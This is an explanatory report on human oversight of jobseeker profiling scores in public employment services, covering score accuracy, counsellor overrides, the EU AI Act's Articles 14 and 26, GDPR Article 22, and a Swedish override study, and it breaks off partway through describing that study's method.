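# What job-centre evidence implies for designing effective human oversight of AI

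## Profiling scores in job centres and the counsellors who review them

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person checks what the system produces and has the power to change or reject it. Public employment services have long done something similar. A statistical model estimates how likely each newly registered jobseeker is to find work, and in most countries that use such models, an employee who meets the jobseeker decides what to do with the estimate. *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) reports that the United States had these models in full operation by 1996 and Australia by 1998. Many of the models are simple by current standards, often a logistic regression, which is a standard formula for turning facts about a person into a probability.

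A public employment service is the state body that registers unemployed people, pays or checks their benefits and helps them look for work. Its local office is a job centre, and the employee who meets jobseekers there and decides on their support is a counsellor. A survey of 78 services in 75 countries found that only 38% of the countries offered the full range, with both income support and labour market programmes such as training (WAPES, the services' world association, *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks*, 2026).

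Employment services sort jobseekers early because most need little help and a minority need a lot. Bach, Kern and colleagues report in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (2023) that 15.2% of 643,690 unemployment spells in German records from 2010 to 2016 lasted more than a year. Officials usually define long-term unemployment as lasting more than a year, though some countries use six months. Intensive counselling for everyone would spend most of the money on people who would soon leave the register anyway. Waiting twelve months to see who is still unemployed would delay help, and a long spell out of work itself makes it harder to find a job.

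Some services sort jobseekers by simple rules, such as age or months on the register. Others rely on the counsellor's judgement, as Germany still does according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Statistical profiling has spread alongside these methods. The OECD's *Harnessing the potential of digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Estonia, Ireland, the Netherlands, Portugal, and Flanders and Wallonia in Belgium among the places that use such profiling.

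### Risk and benefit

A profiling score is a statistical estimate of how likely a jobseeker is to find work, or to stay unemployed, within a set time. The score alone does not show who should get help, because the people with the worst prospects are not necessarily the people whom a programme helps most.

Junquera and Kern set out the difference formally in *From rules to forests* (2025). Let $X$ stand for what the service knows about a person, $Y(0)$ for the outcome without any programme and $Y(d)$ for the outcome after programme $d$. A profiling model estimates a single probability, $\Pr[Y(0)\mid X]$. A model that is meant to choose programmes, which specialists call a targeting model, has to estimate $\Pr[Y(d)\mid X]$ for every programme on offer, and then compare them. Suppose that one jobseeker has a 70% risk of long-term unemployment, which a training course would lower to 68%, while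 another has a 40% risk, which the same course would lower to 25%. A service with one place left would give it to the first person if it went by risk and to the second if it went by benefit. (The numbers are invented.)

Estimating benefit is much the harder task, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the course. *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services* (Körtner and Bonoli, 2021) describes targeting systems that employment services in Canada, the United States and Switzerland all discontinued. The Canadian models often steered most clients to the same programme. Designers also had to group programmes into broad classes such as "computer training" to get enough data, and these classes were of little use to a counsellor who had to pick a particular course. Swiss counsellors in a randomised trial largely ignored the advice, according to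 J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*.

The tools in everyday use mostly predict risk, and officials consider benefit afterwards, when they decide what support each risk group gets. Desiere and colleagues note that both the United States and Austria had moved support towards people in the middle of the risk distribution, partly because programmes may work better for them. Counsellors can also have their own views about who would benefit. According to the project description of *Prediction versus discretion*, a study at the Swedish labour-market evaluation institute IFAU, Sweden's algorithm targets risk, whereas counsellors may target either risk or the largest gain in employment. A counsellor who disagrees with the system may therefore have spotted an error, made one, or been pursuing a different goal.

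### One jobseeker, from registration to decision

Marta is an invented jobseeker, a 52-year-old bookkeeper whose employer has closed. She goes through a process modelled on the one that Austria's employment service designed for its 2018 system.

When a jobseeker registers, the service gathers the data it already holds: her age, gender, nationality and education, any health limitations or care duties, her past jobs and past unemployment, and the state of the labour market in her region. The model uses these data to calculate two scores. The first estimates her chance of at least three months of unsubsidised work within the next seven months, for example 12%. The second estimates her chance of at least six months of such work within two years, for example 23%.

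Cut-offs then convert scores into groups. In the Austrian design, as Desiere and colleagues describe it, a short-term chance above 66% put a jobseeker in the top group, a long-term chance below 25% put them in the bottom group, and everybody else went in the middle. Marta falls into the bottom group by two percentage points. Services must choose the cut-offs, because the statistics don't dictate them. A service that fears missing people in need will set them to flag more jobseekers, and will spend more on people who would have managed without help. The budget can also determine the cut-off. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) describes how the model in the American state of Kentucky ranked claimants in twenty equal bands. The state called the highest-risk band to mandatory training, then the next, until the budget ran out.

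The recommendation is the group a person is assigned to, or the action attached to that group. In Marta's case it is the stream for people with poor prospects, where the Austrian service did not mean to concentrate its effort. Other systems make narrower recommendations. According to the Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match*, the Swedish tool gives one of three answers about a single support scheme: the person is too close to the labour market for it, suitable for it, or in need of deeper support.

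Then Marta meets her counsellor and mentions that a former client of her old firm has asked her to start in six weeks, and that she has nearly finished a payroll certificate. None of this is in the database. It is private information, meaning relevant facts that the reviewer knows and the system does not. A reviewer is anyone charged with checking an AI system's output, such as a counsellor. A system can lack such information by design. The OECD found that Bulgaria's current tool uses only fields with fixed categories, so it ignores the notes that counsellors type up after an interview. Marta's counsellor moves her to the middle group. This is an override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers override.

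The counsellor may still have been wrong, because the job offer might fall through and many people in the model's training data presumably had offers too.

### How much discretion counsellors have

If Marta had lived elsewhere, her counsellor might have received no recommendation, or had no power to override one. *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (2024), a systematic review, set out to examine criticism that centres on the limits on counsellors' discretion and the difficulty jobseekers have in rejecting a score.

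Of the four systems described here, Estonia's leaves counsellors the most discretion. Its tool, used in all offices since October 2020, draws on 60 variables to rate each person's chance of finding work and risk of returning to unemployment, and shows the counsellor the ten factors that weigh most. The counsellor makes every decision, according to the OECD's *Engaging with jobseekers* (2025). Bulgaria's tool proposes a category, which the counsellor can confirm or change. Poland's former system assigned categories by a points formula rather than a statistical model, and the Berlin research institute HIIG reports that its rules made a category difficult to change. When Desiere and colleagues surveyed the field, Ireland used the score and eligibility rules such as age to set the timing and frequency of meetings automatically.

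| Degree of discretion | Country | What the counsellor can do | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as information only | Estonia | Consults the score and decides | OECD, 2025 |
| Recommendation open to free override | Bulgaria | Confirms the proposed category or picks another | OECD, 2025 |
| Restricted override, for instance only with a reason or approval | Poland (former system) | Can change the category, with difficulty | HIIG |
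| Binding category | Ireland | Works within the contact schedule that the score and eligibility rules set | Desiere and colleagues, 2019 |

Real arrangements do not always fit neatly into these categories. The Dutch service had to invite jobseekers with poor scores to an early interview, but its counsellors could also offer extra help to those with good scores. "Compulsory" is also ambiguous, because an employer can require staff to look at a score while leaving them free to disagree with it. Desiere and colleagues list the Flemish tool as compulsory for counsellors, but say in the same paper that it is meant to assist their decisions, not impose them.

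It also matters how much a jobseeker's category affects the services they receive. Bulgarian counsellors have wide freedom to change the category, but the OECD found that jobseekers in different categories received much the same services, so an override there may change little beyond the database record. Anyone inspecting an oversight arrangement would want to know what the category affects before interpreting the override rate.

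### How accurate the scores are

Published accuracy figures, the share of all predictions that turned out right, range from about 60% to 86%. In the 2019 survey by Desiere and colleagues, Denmark reported more than 60%, Flanders 67%, the Netherlands 70%, Ireland between 70% and 86%, and Austria between 80% and 85%. These figures do not establish that Austria had the best model.

The models predict different events. The Danish figure is for unemployment of more than 26 weeks, the Dutch one for unemployment of twelve months, and the Austrian one for spells of unsubsidised work. The test data differ too. *Variational Bayes survival analysis for unemployment modelling* (2021), which presents a model for Slovenia, notes that many published figures cover only a subset of jobseekers, limited by gender, location or education, and that researchers cannot run rival models on the same data.

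A larger problem is that accuracy depends on how common the event is. If 15% of unemployment spells become long-term, a service that predicts long-term unemployment for nobody will be right 85% of the time. Junquera and Kern's table of published results shows how misleading this can be. It lists the German model by Bach and colleagues as 84.6% accurate, but the model caught only 29% of the spells that became long-term, and only 37% of the spells it flagged did so. These three figures are consistent if about 128 of every 1,000 spells in the test data became long-term. In that case, the model flagged about 100 spells, about 63 of them wrongly, and missed another 91 that became long-term, making 154 mistakes in total. Flagging nobody would have produced 128 mistakes and a higher accuracy score.

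The model is still useful to a service with few places to give out, because a flagged jobseeker was nearly three times as likely as the average jobseeker to become long-term unemployed. But a counsellor who defers to every flag because the model is described as "85% accurate" has misunderstood that figure, since nearly two in three flags were false alarms.

Researchers partly avoid the problem by using the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who becomes long-term unemployed than to one who does not. A lottery scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Junquera and Kern put the usual range for jobseeker models at 0.7 to 0.8. Comparing several methods on the same population is better still. Van Landeghem and colleagues report figures for Flanders from a study published in 2019, in which a statistical model classified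 66% of jobseekers correctly, a simple selection rule 58% and a lottery 50%. These results suggest that the models are clearly better than chance but still wrong about a great many individuals.

Bach and colleagues built several models on their German data that performed about equally well overall but flagged considerably different sets of people. Overall performance therefore doesn't identify a single right set of people to flag, and a technical choice that an analyst made months earlier can determine whether a counsellor sees a warning beside a given name.

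Errors in profiling scores take a long time to detect. If a score predicts unemployment of more than twelve months, the service has to wait that long to check it. By then the counsellor has seen many other people; some Estonian counsellors have 200 to 250 clients at once. Even then the result can be ambiguous. Desiere and colleagues report that when the Swedish service checked an earlier tool in 2014, it could not tell whether people who were flagged but found work quickly had been wrongly flagged or had benefited from the early help that followed. Counsellors probably learn little from experience about when to trust a score, though these studies did not measure this.

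### What job centres can show about oversight

This setting appeals to researchers largely because counsellors repeatedly make the same kind of decision, with the same fields of data about each person and a recommendation from the same model. Where the software stores both the recommendation and the final decision, researchers can count overrides. In 20% of cases, counsellors in Catalonia changed the group that a rule-based system had assigned, according to a 2017 evaluation that Junquera and Kern cite. Services choose whether to store this data, and some have not. The Swedish tool of 2014 was a separate web application that saved nothing, so nobody could tell afterwards whether a counsellor had consulted it.

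Researchers can't tell from an override rate alone whether the overrides did any good. They also need data on outcomes, which the state already collects. *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers*, a Swiss-led experiment that Arni registered in 2026, links each jobseeker to unemployment-insurance records and to later earnings and employment in social-security files. Researchers can follow the consequences this far in few other workplaces where people review algorithms.

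Counsellors who often override the scores may have harder clients, which would bias a simple comparison with their colleagues. Some studies avoid this problem through random assignment. The IFAU project uses the random assignment of jobseekers to counsellors in Sweden, and Arni and Körtner, in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (2026), report a field experiment that gave counsellors predictions of unemployment duration and left the final decision to them.

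Three features of job centres limit how far their lessons apply elsewhere. First, nobody is in immediate danger while a counsellor thinks. A person placed in the wrong category may lose months of useful help or have to attend a pointless course, which is a real harm, but it builds up slowly and a later meeting can often correct it. Second, the systems only produce a number or a category, and outside the binding arrangements nothing follows until a human acts. Job centres therefore offer almost no evidence about stopping a system that is already carrying out a task. Third, counsellors can talk face to face with the person the data describes, which many reviewers of AI output cannot do.

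## What the law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires human oversight and other safeguards for the categories of AI system it classes as high-risk. It divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. An employment service that buys a finished profiling tool is a deployer, while one that builds its own tool, or has one built and runs it under its own name, is both provider and deployer.

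Article 14 governs how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 governs how the deployer staffs and runs it.

### Aim and proportion

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text, which the amendments of July 2026 left unchanged. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, so testing before launch does not meet the requirement. The paragraph also mentions suitable interface tools, so an inspector can start by checking whether the counsellor's screen supports oversight, for example by showing the score and the reasons for it and letting the counsellor record disagreement.

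Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This includes the risk of discrimination, which matters for the Austrian model because it used gender, nationality and care duties as inputs. Finding Marta a job faster is not part of that aim, although her employment service will want that too. The paragraph covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and misuse need not be malicious. For example, any provider could foresee that a counsellor might misread a risk score as a measure of who would benefit from a course. An inspector can ask the provider for the list of risks that reviewers should catch, and then ask the reviewers whether they have seen it.

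Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A score that a counsellor merely consults needs less oversight than one that sets the schedule of meetings automatically. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It might build in an override button, for example, and specify the training that counsellors need. An inspector can compare the provider's list with what the deployer does. Both could easily fail to ensure enough time for review, because a provider can write "allow adequate time" into the instructions without knowing how many clients each counsellor has.

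### The five abilities in paragraph 4

Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The duty still falls on the provider, who must supply the system in a way that lets them do so, "as appropriate and proportionate". The paragraph sets no tests, so an inspector has to derive them from the wording.

Point (a) concerns understanding the system's capacities and limitations, and monitoring it well enough to detect and address anomalies. The inspector can check training records to see whether somebody explained the limits, and ask counsellors a few questions to see whether they understood. Counsellors who used the German model by Bach and colleagues, for example, should know how often its flags were false alarms. It is harder to rely on counsellors for monitoring, because outcomes arrive too late for them to notice that the model has begun to fail. The inspector should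 check that someone watches the aggregate figures, and that counsellors have a way to report odd scores and get answers.

Under point (b), reviewers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The text specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which include job-centre scores. The requirement is weak because a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it, which point (b) does not forbid. An inspector can easily check for on-screen warnings and a training module, but would need evidence of behaviour to detect the bias itself. Such evidence could include how long counsellors spend on a case before they accept the recommendation, or whether they notice a seeded error, which is a known mistake in a case placed among their ordinary ones.

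An inspector can test point (c), correct interpretation of the output, in five minutes by opening Marta's record and asking her counsellor what the 23% means. The right answer is her estimated chance of at least six months of unsubsidised work within two years. A counsellor who thinks it is her chance of ever working again has been poorly trained or is using a poorly designed screen. If the screen shows only "bottom group", nobody looking at it can tell that she missed the middle group by two percentage points. Point (c) mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what reviewers may take into account.

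Point (d) is the power to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. It is probably the easiest of the five to observe. The inspector asks for an override on a test record and notes how many steps it takes, whether the software requires a written reason, whether a manager must approve it, and whether the jobseeker's services then change. Bulgaria's unrestricted override would pass at least the earlier parts of that test. If the Act applied to Ireland's automatic contact schedule, as Desiere and colleagues described it in 2019, the schedule would be hard to reconcile with point (d) unless somebody could take a person off it. It is less clear whether rules that require a reason or a manager's approval comply, because they leave the power in place but make it harder to use, and the text doesn't limit how much harder.

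Point (e), the last, is the ability to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. This suits a moving machine better than a score calculated when a jobseeker registers. For a profiling tool, stopping means withdrawing the scores from every office. A single counsellor will rarely have the power to do that, and probably shouldn't. An inspector can ask who may order the withdrawal, how long it takes, whether anyone has rehearsed it, and how the offices would sort new jobseekers the next morning.

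A fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### What Article 26 adds

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This addresses cases where a provider supplies an excellent override button but nobody in the office has the time or authority to use it.

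IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations tend to use an organisational chart to prove they meet this duty. A chart shows who holds which post, but not whether they have authority and support in practice. An inspector would learn more about authority from what happened to the last counsellor who often disagreed with the system, and more about support from caseloads and whether counsellors have an expert to call. The Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case, and paragraph 3 of the article expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

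Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, check that the input data they control are relevant and representative, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. Deployers must tell jobseekers when such a system is used to help make decisions about them.

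The record-keeping rule suits job centres poorly. Deployers must keep the logs that the system generates automatically for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. But Marta's longer-term score is a two-year prediction, so a service that kept logs for only six months would delete it long before anyone could check it. An inspector can reasonably argue that a period "suited to its purpose" must be longer here, subject to data protection law. The counsellor's final decision, which is needed to analyse overrides, may also be stored in a separate case-management program rather than in the AI system's logs.

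### Abilities and results

| Provision | Who must act | What it requires | Type of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | Provider | A design that people can effectively oversee | Ability |
| Article 14(2) | Provider and deployer | Oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks | Aim |
| Article 14(3) | Provider, sometimes with the deployer | Measures in proportion to risk, autonomy and context | Measures |
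| Article 14(4) | Provider | Reviewers who can understand, stay aware, interpret, override and stop | Ability |
| Article 14(5) | Deployer | Two people confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it | Action |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Competent, trained, authorised and supported reviewers | Staffing |
| Article 26(5) and (6) | Deployer | Monitoring and log-keeping | Action |

None of these provisions requires a particular result, such as reviewers catching a certain share of errors or jobseekers ending up better off. Article 14(5) comes closest, because somebody has to carry out the check, but it covers only biometric matches. Elsewhere, a counsellor could have the training, the button and the authority, and still rubber-stamp the system's output, meaning approve it without an assessment that could have led to a different result. On a literal reading, the provider and the deployer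 might both still comply with the law, which helps explain why some critics think oversight laws give false comfort.

The best argument against the literal reading rests on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). If reviewers with ordinary workloads almost never catch the errors they are meant to catch, a supervisor could say that people cannot effectively oversee the system, whatever controls it has. Point (b) of paragraph 4 supports this argument, since lawmakers who thought a formal power was enough would have had no reason to mention automation bias. No court has chosen between the two readings, because the duties do not apply yet. A designer who wants to be safe under either reading would collect evidence of what reviewers achieve as well as what they are able to do.

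### Whether a jobseeker's score is high-risk

These duties apply only to AI systems, and some job-centre tools may not qualify. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that applying the definition requires consulting separate Commission guidelines. A recital of the Act excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so a points formula like Poland's probably falls outside the definition. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition place some uses of logistic regression outside the Act, but they do so in a passage about mathematical optimisation, and it is uncertain whether that passage covers models that score individuals. Many profiling models are logistic regressions, so the answer affects whether the services that run them have these duties.

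If the tool is an AI system, its risk class under the Act depends on its intended use. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 4(a) covers the recruitment or selection of people. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, include many worked examples, one of them from employment agencies. In it, a system ranks candidates for vacancies or suggests vacancies to jobseekers, and agency staff may rely heavily on it to manage large volumes. The Commission treats this system as high-risk under point 4(a) because its recommendations affect which candidates the agency refers to employers. However, this example concerns job matching,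 and none of the examples under either point involves a score for long-term unemployment.

Point 5(a) fits such a score better. The Commission counts employment and training services among the essential public services, and it takes eligibility to include the level of service a person receives. One of its high-risk examples is a system that allocates limited hours of home care among people who already qualify, which closely resembles allocating places in intensive counselling. Sweden's tool appears to be a straightforward evaluation of eligibility, because it classifies people as suitable or unsuitable for one particular scheme. Estonia's tool is a less clear case, because its score is for information only. The Commission places outside point 5(a) a similar system that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support services, but a provider of a profiling tool would struggle to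 rely on that example because a profiling score belongs to a named person.

A provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list under Article 6(3) if the system does only a minor job: a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. But a system that profiles people can never be exempted. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or performance at work, and scoring a jobseeker does that. The profiling rule only removes the exemption, so anyone who argues that a score is high-risk must still show that it falls under point 4(a) or 5(a) of the list.

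A provider cannot take a tool out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer, even if counsellors make the final decisions. In the draft, the European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is intended for. The counsellor's role can help to show that a task is merely preparatory, but producing a specific recommendation on a case is not a preparatory task.

The same draft affects services that want to use AI to check their counsellors. A quality-assurance tool that looks for unusual patterns in completed eligibility decisions can qualify for the exemption, but not if it evaluates the staff themselves, since that is also profiling.

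These positions could still change. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, and it appears not to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national supervisors will probably follow the Commission's approach.

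### Dates and the missing standard

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Sources differ on when this amendment was adopted. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026, but EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The regulation itself is dated 8 July, which is the date to cite. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

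Systems already in use when the duties start must comply only once their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A job-centre tool launched in 2026 and left unchanged could therefore run for almost four years without meeting Article 14. Services often re-estimate their models on newer data, and the amended provision does not specify whether that counts as a significant change of design.

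The amendment also weakened the Act's general duty on training. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. Article 26(2) still requires trained reviewers for high-risk systems, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

A harmonised standard would give providers a detailed specification, and the law would presume that a system built to it complies. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for a set of these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only a standard on quality management, according to the European Parliament. So there was still no harmonised standard for human oversight. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and AESIA, Spain's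 AI supervisor, has a guide to Article 14.

### When a score is itself a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, so job centres do not have to wait until 2027 for a legal test of their oversight. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations look to the GDPR for guidance.

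Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to be spared decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, such as profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A public employment service would normally need to rely on the last exception.

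Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision counts as "solely" automated unless a person with the authority and competence to change it has more than a token role. Having an employee sign off each decision is not enough by itself.

The Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined how its scoring worked but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lender made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

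The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 where a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The referring court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges worried that counting only the lender's act as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA and the lender could not explain a score whose workings it did not know.

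A job centre differs in that the same public body usually calculates the score and acts on it. The ruling does not directly settle such cases, but its reasoning extends naturally to them if counsellors follow the score so regularly that it effectively determines the decision, and if the resulting category significantly affects a jobseeker's support. Austrian courts have considered this question for the system on which Marta's case is modelled.

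Unlike Article 14, this test depends on what people do with a score as well as on what they are able to do. The Court set no threshold for "draws strongly". The Catalan counsellors, who overrode a fifth of the recommendations, could reasonably claim to be deciding for themselves. A service with an override rate of 1% would find that harder to claim, but the rate alone would not prove that its counsellors drew strongly on the score, since they may have agreed with it after a proper assessment of their own.

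## Deciding what the human reviewer should add

Article 14 sets out what reviewers must be able to do, but not what they should contribute beyond the score. An employment service has to decide this itself, because the answer affects who should do the reviewing, how long a review takes and which overrides count as good. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in the American law review article *Humans in the Loop*, list roles a person might play in an automated decision, including correcting errors, adjusting to an unusual situation, correcting bias, justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected and being accountable for the result. They advise lawmakers to choose among such roles and to regulate the person and the system together, instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop".

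In a job centre, the human reviewer's main tasks are to catch errors, add information that only they have, serve an aim that the score leaves out, and answer to the person affected.

Suppose the database gives the wrong year for the end of Marta's last job, so the model treats her as having been out of work for a decade. A careful reader could catch this error without meeting her. They would need to see the model's inputs, have time to check them and know how such records usually go wrong. A service could give this checking to a small specialist team, or automate part of it.

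However carefully a reviewer checked, they would learn that a client wants Marta to start in six weeks only by asking her. A reviewer who is there to add private information therefore needs to talk to the person concerned and have the power to act on the answers.

The score also doesn't account for some of the service's aims, such as helping the people who would benefit most or giving men and women similar access. Counsellors can pursue these aims consistently only if the service writes them down and provides the relevant evidence, for instance on which courses help whom.

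Finally, Marta may want to know why she is in the bottom group, and to challenge the decision. She needs someone who can explain it and has the authority to reconsider it. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer does this, because a decision can be accurate even if nobody explains it to her or hears her objections.

One counsellor may do all four in a single meeting, which becomes a problem when a service judges all four by one number. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, including preventing harm, promoting fairness and improving the quality and accountability of decisions. A single override can improve one of these and worsen another. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research on whether oversight works as mixed. Some of the disagreement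 may arise because studies measure accuracy when the reviewers were trying to do something else.

### When overrides reduce error

Catching errors is the easiest job to put into numbers. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. After review, the error rate is

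$$e(1-s) + (1-e)f$$

The first term counts the errors that the reviewer missed, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer introduced. The total is lower than $e$ only if

$$e \cdot s > (1-e) \cdot f$$

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides 5% of correct ones. The Swedish employment service put the accuracy of the tool it used in 2022 at 68%, which would make $e$ 0.32. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 320 are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 192 of them and misses 128. The reviewer also wrongly overrides 34 of the 680 correct recommendations. That leaves 162 errors, so the error rate falls from 0.32 to 0.162.

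If the same reviewer uses a tool that is wrong only 5% of the time, there are 50 errors per 1,000 recommendations. The reviewer misses 20 of them and spoils an average of 47.5 of the 950 correct recommendations, so the error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. This reviewer reduces errors only when the tool is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. If a service upgrades its model, reviewers who used to reduce errors could therefore start adding to them without changing how they work.

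An inspector will rarely know $e$, $s$ or $f$, but the condition simply means that overrides reduce error if more than half of them are right. With the weaker tool, 192 of the reviewer's 226 overrides (85%) are right, compared with only 39% for the better tool.

The arithmetic assumes that there are two options, so that overturning a wrong recommendation produces the right one, and that all errors are equally harmful. If failing to help someone in need does more harm than wasting a place, a service could reasonably accept a higher error rate. With the better tool, the reviewer would still be worth having if each error they corrected mattered at least 1.6 times as much as each correct recommendation they overturned.

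Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may not improve oversight, because a reviewer who becomes readier to object will usually catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection task, in which people have to tell a real signal from noise. In those terms, $s$ is the hit rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, and the ratio of $s$ to $f$ is what matters. Reviewers need a ratio just over 2 if the tool is wrong 32% of the time, but 19 if it is wrong 5% of the time. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of 12, which is enough in the first case but not in the second.

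Improving that ratio means helping reviewers tell good recommendations from bad ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that they can do this only if they notice the relevant cues, which is harder when the interface is poor, time is short, or reviewers lack attention, motivation or training.

### Forecasts that fail without a visible cause

The figure of 0.32 makes the Swedish reviewers' task look more promising than it was. It is the share of forecasts that turned out wrong, and many of those contained no mistake that anyone could have caught at the time. If ten people each have a 70% chance of finding work and a tool predicts that all ten will find it, the prediction will be wrong for about three of them, even though nothing in their records would have looked odd to a reviewer. A reviewer can correct an error only if something reveals it, such as a wrong date or a fact that the jobseeker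 mentions. For forecasts of unemployment, a value of 0.6 for $s$ is therefore almost certainly too high.

Nobody knows exactly how much of the error is bad luck. Kuikka's *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment* found that even flexible machine learning models trained on Finnish population registers misclassified most of the unemployed. But some error that looks like bad luck comes from missing data. Mueller and Spinnewijn's *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment* (2023) reports that rich Swedish administrative data more than doubled predictive power compared with standard facts about a person. Employment history added the most.

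The Swedish tool of 2022 had much less data. Its designers could use only a single database, and the tool relied so heavily on postcode averages that it struggled to distinguish between jobseekers from the same area. The outcome records were also poor. When the service checked case files by hand, 20–25% mentioned a job or full-time course that staff had never entered in the register. If the service used the same register to calculate the tool's accuracy, some of the supposed errors were correct forecasts. To fix these problems, the service needed better data, which a counsellor reading the same limited record could not have supplied.

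### What Swedish counsellors' overrides achieved

The most detailed evidence on overrides in job centres comes from Sweden. In October 2025, Lovisa Rambjer, an economist at Uppsala University, published results from *Prediction versus discretion*, a study of 130,705 decisions that 892 counsellors made in 2022. Some jobseekers appear more than once. A tool estimated each person's chances of finding work within six months, then recommended independent job search, job-search assistance from a private firm, or intensive support such as training. Counsellors saw the recommendation but not the estimate. Rambjer grouped assistance and intensive support as "a programme" and studied the choice between a programme and independent search.

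Jobseekers booked a time slot online without knowing which counsellor would take it. This came close to assigning them to counsellors at random, and Rambjer confirmed that people who met a frequent overrider were similar in age, education and score to those who met a rare one. Private firms did the coaching and a separate unit did the monitoring, so counsellors did neither. If one counsellor's clients found work more often than another's, the most likely reason was therefore the counsellor's assignment decision.

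A harder problem is that outcomes can be observed only under the decision the counsellor made. When a counsellor sends someone to a programme, nobody can observe whether that person would have found work alone. Economists call this the selective labels problem. It prevents a direct comparison between counsellors and the tool, because the tool would have left some of those people to search alone, and there is no record of how they would have done. Dropping these people would bias the comparison, since counsellors did not pick them at random.

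Rambjer used a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang had developed for American bail decisions. It works in four steps.

1. Take all the jobseekers whose scores lie above some cut-off.
2. For each counsellor, calculate the share of that group whom the counsellor left to search alone, and the share of those people who found work.
3. Draw a line through the counsellors' results and extend it to a counsellor who left everybody to search alone. Because counsellors received near-random clients, this point estimates how the whole group would have fared without a programme.
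4. Repeat this for many cut-offs, to estimate how the tool would have performed at each possible share of independent search.

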